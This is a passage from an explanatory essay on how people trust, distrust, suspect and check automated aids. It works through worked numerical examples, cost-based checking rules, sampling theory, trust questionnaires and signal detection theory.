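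Daniel could fit this description. He expects the aid to save him days of work each week, but also to let something dangerous through eventually. A new employee who has never seen the aid has no particular expectations of it. If both had to mark their trust on a line from "complete distrust" to "complete trust", both might choose the middle, but they are unlikely to behave the same way, because only Daniel has strong reasons both to trust the aid and to distrust it.

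Trust and distrust cannot be completely independent. If a user thinks an answer is 98% likely to be right, they must think it 2% likely to be wrong, and they cannot raise one figure without lowering the other. Trust and distrust can both be high only if they are about different things, such as an aid's speed and its safety, or if the distrust reflects how bad the harm would be as well as how likely it is. The calibration view can accommodate separate levels of trust in speed and safety, but the size of the harm is harder to accommodate because reliability does not measure it.

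Peters and Visser have a more practical argument against thinking only in terms of more or less trust. If people overtrust a machine, lowering their trust will make them rely less on its right answers as well as its wrong ones. They need to be able to identify reasons not to rely on it in a particular case. Suppose Daniel's employer frightens him into rejecting 100 of the aid's 1,000 answers each week, but he has no idea which are wrong. He can expect to reject 98 right answers to catch 2 of the 20 wrong ones. If he can recognise even a modest share of the errors, he will do much better while rejecting far fewer answers.

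Ruth's re-sorting of unusual items showed that specific trust would help Daniel too, so this argument does not prove that distrust is a separate dimension. Peters and Visser acknowledge that the dimension needs more evidence. They cite a reviewer of the organisational research who found that work on the two-dimensional approach mostly repeats common-sense assumptions without testing them.

Distrust in Lewicki and colleagues' sense is also not quite the same as suspicion. The 2006 review defines distrust by confident negative expectations, whereas a suspicious person in Bobko and colleagues' sense is still uncertain. On Lewicki and colleagues' account, Daniel could trust the aid and still watch it warily, but Calhoun and colleagues hold that he has to stop trusting it in order to be suspicious. These theories share the claim that watching a machine for signs of harm involves more than having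 a low opinion of it.

### Two users with the same belief

Ruth and Daniel can differ widely without disagreeing about the aid. Suppose they receive a new aid that is either a good one, which is right 98% of the time, or a poor one, which is right 70% of the time. They think the two are equally likely, and they learn immediately whether each answer was right.

A right answer is 0.98/0.70 = 1.4 times as likely from a good aid as from a poor one, so it multiplies the odds that the aid is good by 1.4. A wrong answer is 0.30/0.02 = 15 times as likely from a poor aid, so it divides the odds by 15. After *r* right answers and *w* wrong ones, the odds that the aid is good are

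1.4^*r* / 15^*w*.

One wrong answer cancels out about eight right ones.

| Answers so far | Odds that the aid is good | Probability that it is good |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 9 right | 20.7 to 1 | 95% |
| 9 right, 1 wrong | 1.4 to 1 | 58% |
| 9 right, 2 wrong | 0.09 to 1 | 8% |
| 17 right, 1 wrong | 20.3 to 1 | 95% |

Ruth will start relying on the aid only if she is at least 95% sure that it is good. She tests it on a batch of ten items before deciding. Daniel relies on it from the beginning and will stop only if the probability falls below 50%. The first nine answers are right and the tenth is wrong.

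Ruth and Daniel now both think there is a 58% chance that the aid is good, but Daniel keeps using it and Ruth still does not. Ruth would need another eight right answers in a row to be satisfied, while Daniel would give up if any of the next eight were wrong. Someone judging their trust by their behaviour would conclude that Daniel trusted the aid and Ruth did not, although they agree on how likely it is to be good.

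The order of the answers also matters. If the wrong answer had come first, the probability would have fallen to about 6% and Daniel would have stopped immediately. Nine right answers after that would have brought it back to 58%, the same as in the original story, but he would have been sorting by hand while he watched them. What he does depends on where he started and what has happened since, as well as on what he now believes.

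Real users also react more strongly to failures than to successes. *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (2021) reports this as one of the two main findings of the limited research on how people adjust their trust. In the illustration, this imbalance comes entirely from the arithmetic, because a good aid rarely makes mistakes, so one error is strong evidence against it. A sharp loss of trust after one failure is therefore not in itself a sign of irrationality or suspicion.

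### Whether two thresholds are enough

A defender of the calibration view can explain the whole illustration without mentioning suspicion, suspended judgement or imagined hostile intent. On this account, Ruth and Daniel have the same belief about the aid but different thresholds for acting on it. Ruth wants good evidence before she starts relying on it, while Daniel wants good evidence before he stops.

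Gao and Lee (2006), in *Extending the Decision Field Theory to Model Operators' Reliance on Automation*, adapted a psychological theory of how preferences build up while a person is deciding. Their model treats trust as a quantity and follows an operator's preference for automatic or manual control as it changes over repeated choices. If a model like this can account for when people switch between the two, suspicion is needed as an additional state only if it explains something else.

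The best candidate is the evidence that people look for. In the illustration, Ruth and Daniel waited for answers and counted the right and wrong ones. A suspicious person also generates alternative explanations, which Bobko and colleagues include in their definition of suspicion, and different explanations lead people to look for different evidence.

Suppose someone has found a way to fool the aid, and 4 of the new supplier's 100 items, all of which got through, are dangerous. Ruth wants to know how reliable the aid is, so she re-sorts 50 items picked at random from the week's 1,000 and has about a 19% chance of finding at least one of the four. Daniel suspects the supplier, so he re-sorts 50 of its 100 items and has a 94% chance for the same amount of work. Both may have started with the same opinion of the aid's overall reliability.

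Ruth would find the dangerous items just as easily if she had a reason to trust the aid less on that supplier's goods, but first she has to think of the possibility. Updating the odds only helps her choose among explanations she has already considered. A person who considers only "good aid" and "poor aid" can watch a thousand answers and become ever more confident in one or the other without concluding that someone is cheating on one supplier's parcels.

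Psychological experiments suggest that distrust may help people consider alternatives. Peters and Visser cite a review by Mayo, which proposes that distrust brings to mind alternatives and associations that conflict with the information at hand. They also cite Fein's finding that suspicion made people less prone to correspondence bias, the tendency to explain what others do by their character and overlook their circumstances. In a series of studies by Posten and Gino, distrustful people remembered more than trusting people or a control group. Posten and Gino suggest that trust draws attention to similarities, while distrust draws attention to differences, which make individual things easier to remember. In one of the studies, trusting people were also more likely to accept misinformation.

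These results fit Daniel well, since an odd item is one that differs from its neighbours. But they come from general research on how people think, not from studies of people supervising automation. The experiments also mix suspicion with distrust, which Bobko and colleagues took care to separate, and they leave it unclear whether suspicion has to involve the idea of harmful intent. A good repair engineer, for example, thinks of several explanations for a fault and tests them one by one, usually without assuming that anyone caused it deliberately.

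A direct test would give two groups the same record of an aid's performance and check that they rated its reliability equally. One group would then hear that someone might have tampered with the aid, and the other that a part might have worn out. If both groups examined the same items, there would be little need to add suspicion to the calibration view as a separate state. If the first group looked for items that someone tampering with the aid would choose, and the second for items that a worn part would affect, their equal trust could not explain the difference.

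## The view that stakes, not trust, should decide how much to check

Ruth and Daniel may agree about how reliable the aid is and not suspect anyone of tampering with it, yet one may still have good reason to check more than the other. On the view that stakes should decide how much to check, whether to make a check depends on how likely an error is, how much harm it would do, how likely the check is to catch it, and how much limited time and attention the check would take.

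### When a check is worth its cost

Let *p* be the chance that the aid's answer on an item is wrong, *d* the chance that a check catches the error if there is one, *L* the loss from an error that nobody catches, and *c* the cost of the check. A check prevents a loss only if the answer is wrong and the check catches it, so on average it saves *p* × *d* × *L*. It is worth making when

*p* × *d* × *L* > *c*.

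Suppose re-sorting an item costs £1 of Ruth's time and catches 80% of errors. As before, the aid gets 5 of 950 routine items wrong and 15 of 50 unusual ones.

| Items | Chance of error | Average saving per check if an error costs £100 | Average saving per check if an error costs £1,000 | Smallest loss that justifies a £1 check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 0.53% | £0.42 | £4.21 | £238 |
| Unusual | 30% | £24 | £240 | £4.17 |

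If an error costs £100, Ruth should re-sort the unusual items and leave the routine ones alone. If it costs £1,000, she should re-sort everything, including the routine items on which she rightly trusts the aid to be correct 99.5% of the time. Her trust is equally high and well founded in both cases, so it can't determine how much she should check.

Trust still matters, because *p* is Ruth's belief about the aid and needs to be accurate. If she knew only the overall figure of 98%, then even when an error costs £100 she would value every check at £1.60 and re-sort all 1,000 items. That would save £1,600 on average for £1,000 of work, whereas re-sorting only the unusual items would save £1,200 for £50. A defender of the calibration view could fairly say that the rule uses well-calibrated trust rather than replacing it. Lee and See's account is compatible with this, since it treats trust as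 only one influence on what people do.

The rule also explains why some diligent checking is worthless. The hourly plotting on the *Royal Majesty* used the GPS's own coordinates, so *d* was zero and the plotting was not worth doing as a check, whatever the stakes.

This simple version of the rule leaves out the errors that checking can introduce. If Ruth wrongly overturns one in 100 correct answers, re-sorting the 950 routine items will remove about four errors and add about nine. That may be acceptable if her mistakes only delay harmless parcels. But if they cost as much as the aid's, she should leave the routine items alone, even at £1,000 per error.

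### How often an ideal observer would look

In 2000, Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki argued that nobody can call an operator complacent without knowing how often an ideal observer would have looked. If operators miss failures in an experiment, that does not show they looked too rarely. Someone watching several instruments cannot look at all of them at once, and will miss something even if they divide their attention in the best possible way.

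Ruth's figures show how much an ideal observer can miss. When an error costs £100, her best option is to re-sort only the 50 unusual items, where she will catch 12 of the 15 errors on average. She will miss the other three and all five errors on routine items, so 40% of the aid's errors will get past her even though she is checking exactly as much as she should. A manager who saw only those errors might well call her complacent.

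*Complacency*, an article by the aviation consultancy Aerossurance, quotes Moray and Inagaki's objection that calling operators complacent blames them for what may be the fault of poor design. Designers have a good deal of control over how much effort a check takes. A ship's officer who has to cross the bridge to compare two readings will reasonably compare them less often than one who has both on the same screen.

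Engineers had been working on the ideal observer for decades. How often someone needs to read a continuously drifting gauge depends on how fast it can move. If its fastest fluctuation has a ten-minute cycle, readings slightly less than five minutes apart are enough, in theory, to reconstruct everything it did. But this result doesn't account for what the readings are for or the time and effort they take.

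Sheridan (1970), in *On How Often the Supervisor Should Sample*, gave a procedure for finding the sampling interval with the highest payoff, assuming that the supervisor resets the controls each time using the best information available. The procedure uses preposterior analysis. Before looking, the supervisor considers each possible reading, works out how much it would improve the decision, and averages these gains, weighted by the probability of each reading. A look is worthwhile if the average gain exceeds the payoff lost by looking.

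A simpler case shows how to calculate the interval between checks. Suppose a machine develops a fault once every 200 hours on average, each fault costs £100 for every hour it goes unnoticed, and each check costs £1. An operator who checks every *T* hours spends £1/*T* an hour on checking. Each fault lasts about *T*/2 hours before the operator finds it, so faults cost an average of £*T*/4 per hour of operation. The total, 1/*T* + *T*/4, is smallest when *T* is 2, so the operator should check every two hours, and faults will go unnoticed for an hour on average. If faults were four times as rare, the best interval would be four hours, so the number of checks would only halve.

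People sometimes check more often than they should. *Supervisory sampling and control* describes an experiment in which participants had to predict a randomly fluctuating signal, with a score that combined a penalty for sampling with the size of their prediction errors. Participants tended to avoid long intervals between samples even when long intervals were best.

Bagheri and Jamieson (2004), in *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments*, applied the idea to complacency. They modelled a flight simulation in which people did several tasks, one of them automated, and put a cost on each way of dividing attention. The best strategy was the same however reliable the automation was. The checking rule can give a similar result. If an error costs £1,000, a £1 check is worthwhile whenever the chance of error is above 1 in 800, so Ruth should check every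 answer whether the aid is 70% or 99.5% reliable.

Bagheri and Jamieson then applied their model to data from earlier research. People whose automation was consistently and highly reliable monitored it less efficiently, as the usual account of complacency would predict, but they became more efficient over time. Bagheri and Jamieson considered this improvement inconsistent with complacency, presumably because a long run of good performance should make a complacent person monitor worse. The participants may instead have been learning how to divide their attention. This conclusion depends on the costs assumed in the model, though. An operator who cares more about one of the other tasks than the modeller assumed will seem inefficient even if she is dividing her attention as she intends.

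Other researchers are less hopeful that experience helps. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a review that also gives attention a central role, concludes that complacency affects experts as well as novices and that simple practice does not overcome it. In *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, Merritt, Ako-Brew and colleagues (2019) define complacency as sub-optimal monitoring and describe a general tendency towards it as similar to trust but distinct from it. Both points fit the view that stakes, not trust, should decide how much to check. But a questionnaire about people's tendencies cannot show that anyone's monitoring is sub-optimal unless someone has worked out how much monitoring would be optimal.

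A person who checks too little may have underestimated the risk or knowingly accepted it. According to Aerossurance, Gemma Innes-Jones proposed in 2012 that investigators should ask about these two possibilities instead of using the label "complacency". Aerossurance applies her idea to a near miss on a railway near Doncaster in 2015. Track workers had walked back safely from a job while trains were running, and assumed they could do the same after lunch. One safe walk is very weak evidence about the next, so the workers seem to have misjudged *p*, and better information about the risk might have helped. It would do little for a worker who already knew the risk and took it to save time.

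### Believing in a system and still checking it

Ferrario and Loi (2022), in *How Explainability Contributes to Trust in AI*, separate what people believe about a system from how closely they monitor it. They draw on the philosophical account of "trust as anti-monitoring", in which trusting someone means relying on them with little or no supervision. *Simple* trust is relying on a system without monitoring it or having any belief about whether it is trustworthy. *Reflective* trust is only the belief that the system is trustworthy. *Paradigmatic* trust combines this belief with reliance without monitoring.

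Ferrario and Loi illustrate the possible combinations with four physicians who use a medical AI.

| | Little monitoring | A lot of monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| Well-founded belief that the AI is trustworthy | Trained physician | Careful physician |
| No well-founded belief that it is | Naive enthusiast | Sceptic |

The trained physician monitors the AI very little, after using it many times, learning its patterns of error and discussing its workings with the engineers. The naive enthusiast also monitors it very little, but only because colleagues recommended it or because it is easy to use. The sceptic started the job a few days ago, has never used the AI and monitors it to find out whether it works. The careful physician believes that the AI does what its makers promise, as long as someone supervises it and catches the obvious errors.

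Ferrario and Loi's careful physician resembles Ruth when an error costs £1,000, except that the physician monitors the AI partly because its outputs are still too unreliable to accept blindly. Ruth could have no such reservation and still check every routine item, simply because the rare error is so expensive. Ferrario and Loi therefore show that belief and monitoring can vary independently, but they do not argue that stakes should decide the amount of monitoring.

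Ferrario and Loi would also say that Ruth's trust is low because she monitors the aid so much, while Lee and See would say it is high because she has a good opinion of the aid. This is mostly a disagreement about the word "trust". Ferrario and Loi differ more substantially from the costs view. In their ideal case, a justified belief that the AI is trustworthy both causes and justifies less monitoring. On the costs view, that belief justifies less monitoring only if it brings the expected saving from a check below the check's cost.

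Monitoring an AI very little does not prove belief in it either. Ferrario and Loi describe a physician who has read about an AI's good test results and correctly believes in it. He would still like to supervise it but is not free to, so he monitors it very little for reasons unrelated to his belief.

The separation matters for the common claim that explaining an AI's outputs makes people trust it. Ferrario and Loi imagine a dermatologist who disagrees with an AI about whether a skin lesion is cancer. He hesitates to overrule it because it is more accurate, on average, than physicians with his experience. He then uses a method that highlights the parts of the image that most influenced the AI's answer, sees that they are far from the lesion, and decides to follow his own judgement. The explanation helped him check this answer but did not make the AI more reliable, and using it meant monitoring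 the AI more closely.

In the checking rule, a good explanation raises *d* or lowers *c*. Suppose an explanation cut the cost of checking a routine item from £1 to 40p. Even if an error cost only £100, a check would save 42p on average, slightly more than it costs. Ruth should then go from re-sorting 50 items a week to re-sorting all 1,000, although her opinion of the aid has not changed.

Patients depend on the physician and the AI together, a pair that Ferrario and Loi call the "AI-user dyad". They argue that explanations could justify the public's trust in the pair by helping the physician catch the AI's mistakes. The public's trust in AI may therefore depend on trusting at least some users not to trust the AI completely. Their argument is philosophical, and they call for experiments to test it. It fails if physicians are wrong more often than right when they overrule the AI.

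### When the user does not know the chance of error

Users rarely know *p*, but to apply the checking rule Ruth only needs to know whether it is above *c*/(*d* × *L*). If an error costs £1,000, this threshold is 1 in 800, and she would need to see about 2,400 right answers in a row to be 95% sure that the aid errs less often than that. A new user has no such record and should check. Wrong decisions near the threshold also cost little. If a £1 check saves only 90p on average, it wastes 10p.

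This reply works less well for disasters. Suppose a missed weapon would cause £1 billion of harm. If the chance of one on a given item is one in a million, a check that catches 80% of them is worth £800. If the chance is one in a billion, the check is worth 80p. Ruth could not work out which figure is closer from a record of a few thousand items, so she cannot use the rule. Whoever decides how much to check will have to rely on judgement about the threat rather than on the aid's record.

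Errors may also be correlated. An aid that works perfectly for 49 weeks and gets every item wrong in the fiftieth has an average error rate of 2%, the same as an aid that makes 20 scattered errors every week. If an error costs £100, each check is worth £1.60 under the rule for both aids, so Ruth should check everything. But with the aid whose errors all fall in one week, her first few checks are worth far more than £1.60 each, and later ones far less. If she re-sorts a few items on Monday morning and they are all right, she has almost nothing to gain from checking the rest. If they are wrong, she can take the aid out of service and prevent hundreds of errors.

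A defender of the stakes view can accept this, because Sheridan's version of the theory already judges the value of a check by the decisions it might change. The rule for single items is a shortcut that works when errors are independent. But to use Sheridan's version, Ruth would need to know how errors cluster as well as how often they occur, and she is even less likely to know how they cluster.

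### Why some checks should be random

The rule also assumes that Ruth's checking does not affect *p*. If she re-sorts only unusual items, a smuggler who notices this will make his parcels look routine. Her weekly figures will seem as good as ever, because she does not check the routine-looking parcels that contain the new errors.

Something similar can happen without an attacker. Suppose the aid's developer uses Ruth's corrections to update it, and she corrects only unusual items. If an update made the aid better on those items but worse on routine ones, the developer would see only the improvement.

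Ruth can protect herself by also re-sorting one routine item in eight, chosen at random, or about 119 items a week. Normally she would find an error about once every two weeks. If the error rate on routine items rose to 5%, she would find about five a week. The choice has to be random because someone who discovered that she checked every eighth item could put his parcels between the ones she checked.

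Random checks can also deter. If a smuggler gains £1,000 when a parcel gets through and loses £9,000 when Ruth catches it, he loses money on average once she catches more than 10% of his parcels. Her checks catch 80% of errors, so she needs to check slightly more than one parcel in eight.

The 119 checks would look wasteful under the ordinary rule, because they save only about £50 a week if an error costs £100, and the better they deter smugglers, the less they find. But if Ruth stopped for that reason, the smugglers could come back. *A Note on Strategic Sampling in Agencies* deals with this kind of problem, in which sampling is mainly meant to deter someone rather than to detect faults afterwards. It shows how to calculate the gain from additional sampling and weigh it against the cost. For Ruth, that gain has to include the parcels that smugglers decide not to send.

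Deterrence works only on people who have something to lose. A smuggler who can post parcels anonymously risks little more than the parcel, and if Ruth catches only one in ten, his first attempt will probably succeed. She would have to check far more of the routine items to stop him, or find a check that picks out his parcels.

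## Are trust and distrust one scale or two?

Researchers have mostly used questionnaires to test Lewicki and colleagues' idea that a person can trust and distrust the same thing at once.

If trust and distrust form one scale, distrust is low trust. Someone who strongly agrees that the aid will help must disagree about as strongly that it will do harm. Whatever raises trust lowers distrust by a similar amount, and the two changes have the same effects on behaviour. If there are two scales, some users will score high on both, some events will change one score but not the other, and each score will predict different behaviour.

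If trust and distrust are two separate scales, combining them into a single score can hide differences between people. Suppose a questionnaire has seven trust items and five distrust items. Daniel marks 6 out of 7 on every item, and a new employee marks 2. If a researcher reverses the distrust answers and averages all twelve items, Daniel scores 4.3 and the new employee scores 3.7. Both scores are close to the midpoint of 4, although the two people answered every item differently.

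### The checklist of Jian, Bisantz and Drury

Jian, Bisantz and Drury published a questionnaire of this kind in 2000. Researchers on trust in AI now use it far more than any other, as Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues note in *To Trust or Distrust AI* (2024). Seven of its 12 items express trust and five express distrust, and people rate each from 1 ("not at all") to 7 ("extremely"). Jian and colleagues reported correlations of −0.95 to −0.96 between ratings of trust and distrust. These are close to −1, a perfect inverse relationship, so they concluded that the two were opposite ends of one dimension.

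Later researchers tested this with factor analysis, a method for finding a few underlying quantities that could explain why people's answers are correlated. Spain and colleagues studied the checklist with automation and found separate factors for trust and distrust. Perrig and colleagues found the same two factors with an AI that estimated property values, but their AI always performed well.

Scharowski and colleagues therefore included AI that performed badly. They showed 1,485 people in the United States two videos each, one of a chatbot and one of a self-driving car. For each person, one system worked well and the other failed. The failing chatbot stated that 50 was bigger than 5,000, and the failing car did not appear to slow down for a pedestrian at a crossing. Participants filled in the checklist after each video.

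| Measure of fit | Value that counts as good | One factor | Two factors |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMSEA (misfit, allowing for the model's complexity) | below 0.06 | 0.157 | 0.103 |
| SRMR (typical gap between predicted and actual correlations) | 0.08 or less | 0.085 | 0.051 |
| CFI (improvement on assuming that the items are unrelated) | 0.95 or more | 0.887 | 0.952 |

The two-factor model fits much better than the one-factor model but still falls far short of the first standard, so the questions probably have some structure that neither model captures. Part of that structure may come from the questions' topics. According to the review *Measurement of Trust in Automation* (2021), some of the checklist's questions correspond closely to ability, integrity and benevolence, while others address trustworthiness less directly.

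The number of factors can also change with experience. *Development of a Chinese Human-Automation Trust Scale* (2024) found two dimensions in people's initial trust in consumer products, but three after they had done a task, in line with Lee and See's model. Finding two factors in a questionnaire does not by itself show that one is trust and the other distrust.

A high Cronbach's alpha, the standard measure of how consistently people answer a set of items, does not justify combining all 12 items into one score either. Razin and Feigh (2023) point out in *Converging Measures and an Emergent Model* that alpha assumes a single factor and rises as a questionnaire gets longer. In the video experiment, alpha was 0.94 for the trust items and 0.88 for the distrust items. If the two sets had been unrelated, alpha for all 12 would still have been about 0.84, above the 0.8 that Razin and Feigh recommend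 for a well-established scale.

Razin and Feigh conducted a meta-analysis of validated questionnaires and concluded that researchers were converging on a model of trust with several factors. Such a model could fit either one scale or two, because each factor could range from trust to distrust. A user might, for instance, rate an aid's competence highly and its makers' motives poorly. Razin and Feigh also describe a simpler method, with one question about trust and another about distrust. They consider it well validated but think it reveals little about what trust consists of.

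### Whether trust and distrust have the same causes

The average scores in the video experiment look very much like one scale.

| Video | Trust | Distrust | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot that answers correctly | 4.57 | 2.31 | 6.88 |
| Chatbot that answers wrongly | 2.00 | 4.81 | 6.81 |
| Car that drives safely | 4.10 | 2.90 | 7.00 |
| Car that drives dangerously | 2.06 | 4.95 | 7.01 |

The bad chatbot scored 2.57 points lower on trust than the good one and 2.50 points higher on distrust. For the cars, the differences were 2.04 and 2.05. But each video showed an AI that did consistently well or consistently badly, which gave viewers little reason for mixed feelings. Scharowski and colleagues describe a case that would be a better test, a chatbot that writes good poems but can't supply accurate scientific references. A defender of one scale could still say that the user has high trust in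 the chatbot's poems and low trust in its references.

Individual answers look less like one scale. Trust and distrust correlated at −0.70 across all the responses, partly because the bad videos lowered trust and raised distrust for almost everyone. Among people who watched the same video, the published averages and standard deviations imply a correlation of only about −0.46, or about −0.55 after correcting for random error. Some of this weakness may be due to viewers of the bad videos marking the lowest possible trust, which left no room for differences between them. Even so, two people who trusted the same chatbot equally could give quite different answers about distrust.

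Evidence from elsewhere is mixed. *Trust and distrust in information systems at the workplace* found that the credibility of a system's information helped to predict both trust and distrust, as we would expect if they were one scale. Scharowski and colleagues cite research on websites in which different features contributed to trust and to distrust. They also cite brain imaging that linked trust more to areas involved in reward and prediction, and distrust to areas involved in intense emotion and fear of loss. The imaging is weak evidence for two scales, though, because separate mechanisms can respond to opposite ends of one scale, as the skin's separate receptors for warmth and cold do with temperature.

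### The objection about wording

All the checklist's trust items are favourable to the machine and all its distrust items are unfavourable. People sometimes overlook or misunderstand negatively worded items, and some tend to agree with any statement in a questionnaire. Either tendency could separate the two sets of answers even if trust and distrust were a single attitude.

A small habit would be enough. Suppose trust is a single quantity that varies between people with variance *V*, and a tendency to mark high numbers varies independently with variance *H*. The tendency raises a person's trust and distrust scores equally. If there is no other error, the correlation between the two scores is

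−(*V* − *H*) / (*V* + *H*).

This equals −0.70 when *H* is about 0.18 times *V*. So a habit that varies less than a fifth as much as trust could produce the correlation in the video experiment, and two factors would fit better than one in a factor analysis.

Scharowski and colleagues acknowledge this problem, noting that wording has distorted the factors in questionnaires about usability and the look of websites. They reply that there are good theoretical reasons to separate trust from distrust, whereas researchers had none for splitting those other scales. But the questionnaire evidence is supposed to test that theory.

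Their other evidence is how trust and distrust correlated with participants' feelings. Positive feelings correlated 0.41 with trust but only −0.17 with distrust, while negative feelings correlated −0.32 with trust and 0.46 with distrust. If distrust were simply trust reversed, the two correlations in each pair should be equal in size. However, a habit of marking high numbers would raise all four correlations. Adding 0.12 to correlations of 0.29 and −0.29 gives 0.41 and −0.17, and adding 0.07 to −0.39 and 0.39 gives −0.32 and 0.46. The differences in size would therefore also be expected if the wording objection is right.

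A better questionnaire would vary the subject of the items separately from their wording.

| | Favourable to the aid | Unfavourable to the aid |
|---|---|---|
| About help | "It will help me" | "It will not help me" |
| About harm | "It will not harm me" | "It will harm me" |

Trust and distrust items may form two factors because of how they are worded, or because people have separate expectations of help and harm. If wording is responsible, answers to favourably worded items should correlate with each other, as should answers to unfavourably worded ones, whether the items are about help or harm. If people have separate expectations, answers about help should correlate with each other, as should answers about harm, however the items are worded. A questionnaire with only favourable trust items and unfavourable distrust items can't distinguish these explanations, because both predict the same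 two groups of answers.

*Understanding Fear of Opportunism in Global Prize-Based Science Contests* comes closer to this design. It measured trust in InnoCentive, a company that runs such contests, with seven items, three of them unfavourable, such as "I don't think InnoCentive treats me fairly". Trust and fear of opportunism, the worry that someone will take unfair advantage, correlated at −0.55, and two factors fit better than one. Because the trust items included unfavourable ones, wording alone does not easily explain this separation. However, a contestant's fear of being cheated may differ from a user's distrust of a machine.

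### Measuring suspicion

Researchers also test whether an attitude is distinct by examining its *nomological network*, the set of relations it should have with other traits and attitudes. Lyons, Stokes and colleagues (2011) took this approach to suspicion of information technology in *Trustworthiness and IT Suspicion*. Calhoun and colleagues describe a later 20-item scale that measures suspicion as a temporary state, based on the definition that combines uncertainty, perceived harmful intent and mental effort.

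Six items on this scale measure perceived harmful intent, five uncertainty, four mental activity and five general suspicion. Eight of the 20 are reverse-scored, spread across every group except mental activity. If answers on this scale cluster by subject, wording is a less likely explanation than it is for Jian and colleagues' checklist.

Calhoun and colleagues gave the scale to 261 students who had chosen routes for simulated military convoys with the help of an automated adviser. Alpha was 0.92 for the whole scale. A model with four factors, one for each group of items, fit better than a model with one, but its fit was marginal, with a CFI of 0.85 and an RMSEA of 0.09. The four scores were also strongly correlated, at 0.57 to 0.78. None of the models in the study included a factor for wording, so wording could still account for some of the poor fit.

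Students who were generally more trusting of other people were slightly less suspicious of the adviser. The correlations ranged from −0.15 to −0.21 for overall suspicion and three of its four parts, but the correlation with the fourth, uncertainty, was not significant. Even the strongest correlation accounts for only about 4% of the differences between people. In student samples, suspicion was also positively correlated with a general suspicion of what people say and with general mental ability, the second of which fits the idea that suspicion takes mental effort.

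Calhoun and colleagues found that the students' suspicion of the adviser was weakly related to how much they trusted other people. This doesn't show that suspicion of a machine is separate from trust in that machine, because a trusting person may still doubt an adviser that has just recommended the worst route. To test whether the two are separate, the researchers would also have had to ask the students how much they trusted the adviser.

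The suspicion scale is also scored partly as if trust and suspicion were opposites, which is something it might be used to test. Agreeing with the item "I had confidence in the integrity of the whole process" lowers a person's suspicion score. That is reasonable if trust and suspicion exclude each other, but it makes the scale partly a measure of low trust.

Averaging the items causes another problem, because the definition of suspicion requires all three elements. Suppose a student is certain that an enemy controls the adviser. On a seven-point scale, she marks 7 for harmful intent and general suspicion, and 1 for uncertainty and mental activity. After reverse-scoring, her average is 4.3, slightly above the midpoint, although by definition she is not suspicious.

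### What behaviour would settle the question

Peters and Visser argue that trust protects people against disuse and distrust protects them against overtrust. If so, the two should affect different decisions. Scharowski and colleagues suggest testing whether high distrust predicts reliance better than low trust does. That result would not show that trust and distrust are separate scales, because distrust items might measure the same attitude more accurately. Finding that both scores together predict behaviour better than either alone would not show it either, because two imperfect measures of the same attitude can also predict better than one.

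An experiment could try to change trust and distrust separately. Suppose every user of the screening aid sees the same record of its errors and loses the same amount of money for each error they miss. The experimenters tell a random half of the users that experienced colleagues find the aid very helpful. They also tell a random half, chosen independently of the first, that the aid's maker once concealed a fault in another product. They then record how often people use the aid and how often they check its answers.

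If trust and distrust are two scales, praise from colleagues should make people use an automated aid more without checking it less, and news of a concealed fault should make them check it more without using it less. One scale could not easily explain that pattern, and neither could questionnaire wording, because the evidence would be people's behavior. One scale would be enough if each piece of news moved use and checking in opposite directions.

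## Does a suspicious user catch more errors?

A manager who encourages Daniel to be suspicious presumably hopes that he will find more of the aid's 20 errors a week. Daniel could do so by objecting to more of its answers. If he objected to all 1,000, he would catch every error, but his objections would not help anyone tell the wrong answers from the right ones. The number of errors a user catches therefore means little unless we also know how many right answers the user objected to.

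### Sensitivity and criterion

Signal detection theory separates two reasons why a person might catch more errors. *Sensitivity* is how well the person can tell wrong outputs from right ones. *Criterion* is how strong the signs of error must be before the person calls an output wrong.

Suppose each item leaves Daniel with a stronger or weaker impression that the aid has got it wrong. The impression is usually stronger when the aid really is wrong, but some right answers look odd and some wrong ones look fine. Daniel flags an item when his impression passes a cut-off. In the standard version of the theory, the impressions from right answers form a bell curve, and those from wrong answers form another of the same width, further along the scale. The distance between the two peaks, in standard deviations, is his sensitivity, or *d′*:

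*d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*).

*H* and *F* are the shares of wrong and right answers, respectively, that the user flags. The function *z* turns a share into a position on the bell curve, so *z*(50%) is 0 and *z*(1%) is about −2.3.

Daniel first flags 10 of the 20 errors and 10 of the 980 right answers, which gives a *d′* of 2.32. His manager then tells him to be more suspicious, and he lowers his cut-off until he flags 16 errors. If his sensitivity has not changed, *z*(*F*) is now 0.84 − 2.32, or −1.48, so he flags 7% of the right answers, or about 68.

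| | Errors flagged (of 20) | Right answers flagged (of 980) | Share of flags that are correct | *d′* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel at first | 10 | 10 | 50% | 2.32 |
| Readier to object | 16 | 68 | 19% | 2.32 |
| Better evidence | 16 | 10 | 62% | 3.16 |

Suppose Daniel reverses the aid's decision on every item he flags. At first he corrects ten errors and creates ten, so the week still ends with 20 mistakes, the same number the aid would have made without him. When he is readier to object, he leaves 4 errors and creates 68, making 72 in total. With better evidence, the total falls to 14.

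Daniel does much less damage if he re-sorts the flagged items carefully before overruling the aid. If he objects more readily, he then has to re-sort 84 items instead of 20 to find six more errors. The extra work may be worthwhile if a missed error does enough harm, but the shift in criterion does not make him any better at recognising errors.

A user needs better evidence to flag more errors without also flagging more right answers. This evidence might come from a longer look at each item, a second instrument, or knowledge of where the aid tends to fail. Suspicion can lead a user to such evidence, as it did when Daniel re-sorted the new supplier's parcels. But if he had suspected a different supplier, he would have spent the same effort and found none of the dangerous parcels.

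### Machines that vary and machines that don't

The best-known experiments on monitoring varied how consistently the automation performed. This may have had an effect similar to making participants suspicious, although the experiments were not designed to do that.

In *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance*, Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues (1992) tested 24 adults on a simple flight simulation. Participants used a joystick to keep a circle centred and ran pumps to keep two fuel tanks at the right level. They also supervised an automated system that monitored four meters. In every ten-minute block, a pointer moved away from its normal position 16 times. The automation corrected most of these faults. When it failed to, the participant had ten seconds to notice the pointer and press the right key.

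For some participants, the automation caught 14 of the 16 faults in every block (87.5% reliability). For others, it caught 9 (56.25%). For the rest, it alternated between these two levels every ten minutes. All participants knew that the automation was not completely reliable and that their job was to catch its failures.

Participants whose automation alternated between high and low reliability soon detected more than 80% of its failures, while those whose automation stayed at one level detected far fewer. Within the constant group, people whose automation failed seven times in every block did not monitor it significantly better than people whose automation failed twice.

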